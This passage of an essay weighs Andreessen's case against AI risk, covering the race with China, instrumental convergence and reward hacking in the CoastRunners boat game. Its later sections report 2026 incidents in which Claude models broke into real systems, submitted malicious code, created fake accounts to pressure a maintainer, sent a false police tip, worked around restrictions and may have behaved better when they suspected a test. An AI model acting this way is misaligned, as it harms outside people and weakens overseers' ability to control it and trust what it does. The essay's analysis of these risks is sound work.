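Some accelerationists accept that AI is dangerous and still want to hurry. Andreessen calls a Chinese victory in AI the single greatest risk of all, because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control populations and intends to export that vision. He recommends Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union, which was to outcompete it. This argument assumes that AI will be very powerful. If AI were good only for tutoring, it would hardly matter which country led. A Chinese lead is frightening only if AI can do great harm in the wrong hands, so anyone who uses the argument has already granted step 2.

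It is still a strong argument against stopping alone, since a country that stops may hand the lead to its rival. Amodei accepts this. In January 2026, Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, and in November he delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

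Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Restricting exports of advanced chips, for example, slows China without requiring American companies to rush. With a lead of several months, the United States can delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but it can't delay for several years unless China slows down too.

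Speed alone is also not enough to keep a lead. The hackers of 2025 did not need a Chinese model as good as Claude, because they could use Claude. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, would have the whole model. Lotz reports that Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. If the extra time prevents a theft, it helps win the race Andreessen cares about.

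In the manifesto, Andreessen adds a moral argument for speed, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded the next day by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That reply is fair if medicine uses narrow systems, which governments could leave alone while restricting others. It is less convincing if the same general model writes software and searches for drugs, because slowing that model also slows the medicine. Amodei (2026) faces this tradeoff and still wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

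Some more invented numbers show why a person could believe both things. Suppose that AI will one day save 10 million lives a year, and that a six-week delay postpones all of this by six weeks. About 1.15 million people then die because of the delay, which is a terrible loss. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion, or some 7,000 times as many. So the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 7,000. Andreessen can reject the calculation only by holding that the danger is smaller than that, or that six weeks would do nothing to reduce it. Anyone who proposes a delay should answer the second reply, because a pause in which nobody makes AI safer would lead to the same deaths without preventing any.

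## Whether people would stay in control of AI that powerful

Andreessen accepts that people will misuse AI, but he thinks a machine has no motive of its own to hurt anyone, however powerful it becomes. This is his main defence against step 3 of the numbered argument. It combines three claims: AI is not alive, it has no goals, and people own and control it. Each claim would prove something different. A chess program isn't alive, but it plays to win. A lorry with failed brakes has a legal owner and no goals, but it can still kill someone.

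### What follows if AI is not alive

Andreessen is probably right that machines have not inherited anger or a taste for power, since they have no ancestors that fought over food and mates. This is a good answer to fears of killer robots like those in films. In their Stratechery interview, Thompson offered him a version of the argument based on anatomy. He suggested that human drives come from the older parts of the brain and intelligence from the neocortex, which evolved later, so AI may be like a neocortex on its own.

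But people often do great harm without anger. The neuroscientist Sam Harris gives the example of builders, who don't hate ants but destroy them without a qualm when they live on a building site. Harris and Andreessen debated the significance of evolution, among other subjects, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), episode 324 of Harris's podcast *Making Sense*. Evolution may well explain why humans are aggressive, but the builders in Harris's example kill the ants without feeling any aggression.

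A machine also doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot ordered to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off, so the order alone gives it a reason to stay on. Very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or getting money, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

One commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz's 2023 post setting out his single-dial theory, gave Andreessen a better defence on this point than his own. The commenter argued that an AI learns to protect itself only if its training leaves it very free to act, and that such an AI was useless in practice. That was a fair description of 2023, when the leading chatbots mostly answered one message at a time. Companies have since rewarded their models for completing long tasks on computers, because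 customers will pay for that. This weakens the commenter's reason for expecting that models won't learn to protect themselves, though it doesn't prove that they have.

### Goals without wants

The word "goal" can mean something a creature wants, or just a result a system steers towards. A thermostat wants nothing, but it steers a room towards 20 degrees. The objection requires only that AI have goals in the second sense. If Andreessen means that AI feels no desires, he may be right, though nobody knows how to check. If he means that it doesn't steer towards results, his own promises count against that claim. A good tutor keeps trying explanations until the child understands fractions, and a machine that cures a disease has to keep trying compounds until one works.

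An AI gets goals of this kind from its training and then from its users' instructions. In training, developers set it tasks, score the results and adjust the billions of numbers inside it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reads the task, takes an action such as opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next action, until it judges that the task is done. Agents are useful because nobody has to list their actions in advance, but for the same reason they can reach a result by a route that nobody wanted.

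*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, published by OpenAI in 2016, describes a harmless example. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's own points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. They expected it to race. Instead, it circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The program had no malice toward the other boats. It did what its designers had rewarded, which was earning points, when they had wanted it to race.

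Andreessen's remark that AI "has what we design into it" is therefore true of the scoring but often false of the behaviour. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about advanced AI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that developers grow a modern AI through training and cannot debug it as they would ordinary software. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can trace the fault to something they wrote, understand it and usually fix it.

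Andreessen told Stratechery that anyone can understand AI from textbooks, because it is matrix multiplication and linear algebra. Textbooks explain that mathematics, but not why a particular set of billions of numbers produces a poem in one conversation and a threat in another. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, and often do, but that is more like training a dog than correcting a typing error.

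### Accidents that nobody wanted

Patel illustrates the point about intentions with two disasters. He writes that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear power station did not want it to melt down, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a deadly pandemic.

The Wuhan example is weak, because nobody has established that Covid-19 came from the institute. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals at a market, while some intelligence agencies favour a laboratory leak. The escape of the SARS virus from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 is better documented. Nine people fell ill and one of them, the mother of an infected researcher, died.

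Chernobyl is a much better example for Patel's purpose. In April 1986 the operators were running a safety test and had disabled some of the reactor's protective systems for it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods that should have stopped the reaction briefly sped it up, because of a design flaw that nobody had properly explained to them. The reactor exploded even though the Soviet state owned it, trained staff were running it, and they had an off switch.

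Accelerationists draw a different lesson from nuclear power. In his manifesto, Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until it is known to be safe. He says its supporters invented it to stop countries from building nuclear power stations on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Thompson argued similarly in the interview that nuclear power has a very good safety record, even counting the Soviet disasters. Coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, which supports his claim.

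Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) replies that Andreessen has the history backwards. It says careless early deployment, and the accidents that followed at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, made people so cautious about nuclear power. Both sides may be right, since people were probably too frightened of reactors and the accidents were a large part of the reason. If so, an industry that wants to grow quickly has a selfish reason to be careful at the start.

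A good average record is also less reassuring when the worst case has no limit. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months and may kill several thousand more through cancer, but a reactor can't copy itself, as a powerful AI might.

An AI agent also differs from a reactor because it can plan. Engineers can measure what a reactor's containment wall withstands and then build it thicker, but an agent may look for a way around a restriction that blocks its task, and a more capable agent will find more ways. Patel's comparison understates the difficulty of controlling AI in this respect. But it also overstates the difficulty, because an agent, unlike a reactor, can understand an instruction to stop, and a well-trained one will usually obey it.

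### What control would take

Legal ownership of an AI system doesn't guarantee control over it. A dog's owner can be sued if it bites someone, but still has to hold the lead to control it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that to control an AI system, people would need to understand what it is doing and why, and be able to change its goals, limit what it can do, refuse it permission and turn it off.

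Aguirre imagined building a nuclear reactor for someone else. Asking the client whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100 would be so annoying that he would probably make many of the decisions himself. The client would lose control because consulting them takes too long, even though nobody rebelled.

Andreessen's idea of augmentation, in which people keep making the decisions, faces the same pressure. The faster and better an AI works, the more a human check slows it down, and a company that checks everything may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even rare failures would matter if AI became the control layer for everything. If it carried out ten billion tasks a day and did something seriously unintended in one of every million, people would have to catch 10,000 such actions a day.

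### What would count as a test

Andreessen has a practical account of how people would stay in control. He told Stratechery that engineers build a thing, test it, find the risks along the way and work out how to contain them. He thinks humanity has an excellent record of this, and that the world would be much worse if people had applied the precautionary principle to fire or the wheel. This is a better argument than his toaster comparison because here he explains where control would come from. But it holds only if people survive the mistakes they learn from and testing reveals the dangers in time.

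When Andreessen proposed warning signs, such as an AI that builds chip plants, he joked about a hostile baby AI in a Californian laboratory that is desperate to take over the world but can't get any chips because Nvidia has run out. Shortages and building work would in fact slow down any AI that needed its own factories, but an AI that could get into other people's computers would have less need for them. Thompson asked whether people could then just pull the plug, and Andreessen moved on to the hitman without answering.

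Thompson also mentioned his strange encounter with Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Andreessen laughed and described a meme in which a monster can't understand why a human isn't afraid of it, and the human replies, "Write this email". The meme illustrates how useful AI is, but a useful AI can still be dangerous, particularly once people let it send emails as well as write them.

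Andreessen is right that a forecast of extinction is hard to test, because nobody would survive to confirm it. But critics can break the forecast into smaller claims, such as that a capable agent will sometimes harm outsiders in ways its developers did not intend, and that it will continue even when it has identified the harm as real. Researchers can test both claims by changing one fact at a time and counting how often the agent acts harmfully. If harmful actions became rarer as models became more capable, even when there was no sign of a test, that would be good evidence for Andreessen's view.

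He gave little sign of a change of mind in the first half of 2026. In January his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) with a summary that still called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. In May he discussed the rise of AI agents with Rogan and said he expected the long-term effects of AI to be overwhelmingly positive. His complaint about institutional barriers in a June conversation with Girishankar also suggests that his view hadn't changed, since anyone who thinks control is an unsolved technical problem would rank a technological barrier high on the list. The most relevant evidence came out over the next four months.

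### The incidents of 2026

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

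The false instructions partly excuse the models, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A more troubling case arose in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers don't use it under these conditions. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

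The institute then replayed the scenario with changes and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

This is close to the kind of test Andreessen asked for, because changing that one fact could have stopped the attacks, but didn't. The result also answers his reply to the paperclip story, that chatbots' moral reasoning proves a brilliant machine would not be morally blind. Mythos 5 could often identify the attack as wrong, but that did not reliably stop it from attacking.

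Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, as Andreessen would expect when engineers find a fault and work on it. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from behaving better when they think they are being tested. The institute's result can't show how much.

Anthropic reported a wider set of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which ended up in spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

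The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay is more worrying than the tip because the first item on Aguirre's list is understanding what a system is doing, and a company that employs many safety researchers took weeks to find out what its own model had done.

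Andreessen presents human control as part of what AI is, but in these cases, models that people owned and were supervising did things those people had not intended. Control depended on the quality of the set-up and the training, as it does with reactors. The cases are not evidence that Claude wished anyone harm. A model that breaks into a company to finish an exercise is more like the boat in the lagoon, except that the company is real. Testers who set a model to attack things should also expect some attacks. Nor do the cases show that the models could cause a catastrophe, since the damage was small and the developers could still withdraw the models' access.

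### Hanson's successors

The economist Robin Hanson responds differently to the fear of losing control, by accepting that it will eventually happen. Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth one day and its rulers to be rather unlike us. Hanania still counts him as an optimist by the standards of this debate. Hanson doubts that an AI will suddenly improve itself beyond everyone's reach, and the machines should have something in common with us for at least a while.

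Zvi Mowshowitz at first summed up this position as expecting human extinction, and Hanson objected in the comments on Mowshowitz's newsletter. Hanson wrote that he expected "a lot of change over the long run to our descendants" but thought "extinction" had the wrong connotation. He asked whether "your ancestors from a million years ago" are extinct just "because we are now quite different from them".

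Mowshowitz apologised for not checking with Hanson and rewrote the passage. In the new version, he wrote that Hanson expects biological humans to be replaced by machines that are very different from us and mostly do not share our values. Mowshowitz would call this extinction, he wrote, while Hanson considers the machines our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse. Hanson found "mostly" too strong and answered, "I expect some differences, but not mostly different." He agreed that change would probably be faster than in the past, but didn't see how speed was relevant to the word "extinction".

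The speed of the change matters a lot to the people alive at the time. Over a million years, people can change beyond recognition while every generation raises its own children and dies of ordinary causes. If machines replaced humanity within a few decades, billions of living people would have to die early, stop having children, or live under rulers they could not remove. Calling the machines descendants doesn't settle which of these would happen, and most people would care more about that than about what the machines are called.

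A reader of Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* complained that he had not explained why anyone should care about having AI descendants, when neither instinct nor tradition has taught us to. Part of Hanson's answer may be that he doesn't expect the present order to last. In *Robin Hanson*, Faggella introduces him as warning that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that without a radical change of course our world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive successor.

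Hanson's view is consistent, but it does not support Andreessen's promise that people will go on owning and controlling AI. Hanson expects people to lose control eventually, and he defends what comes afterwards. He could accept every step of the numbered argument and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe.
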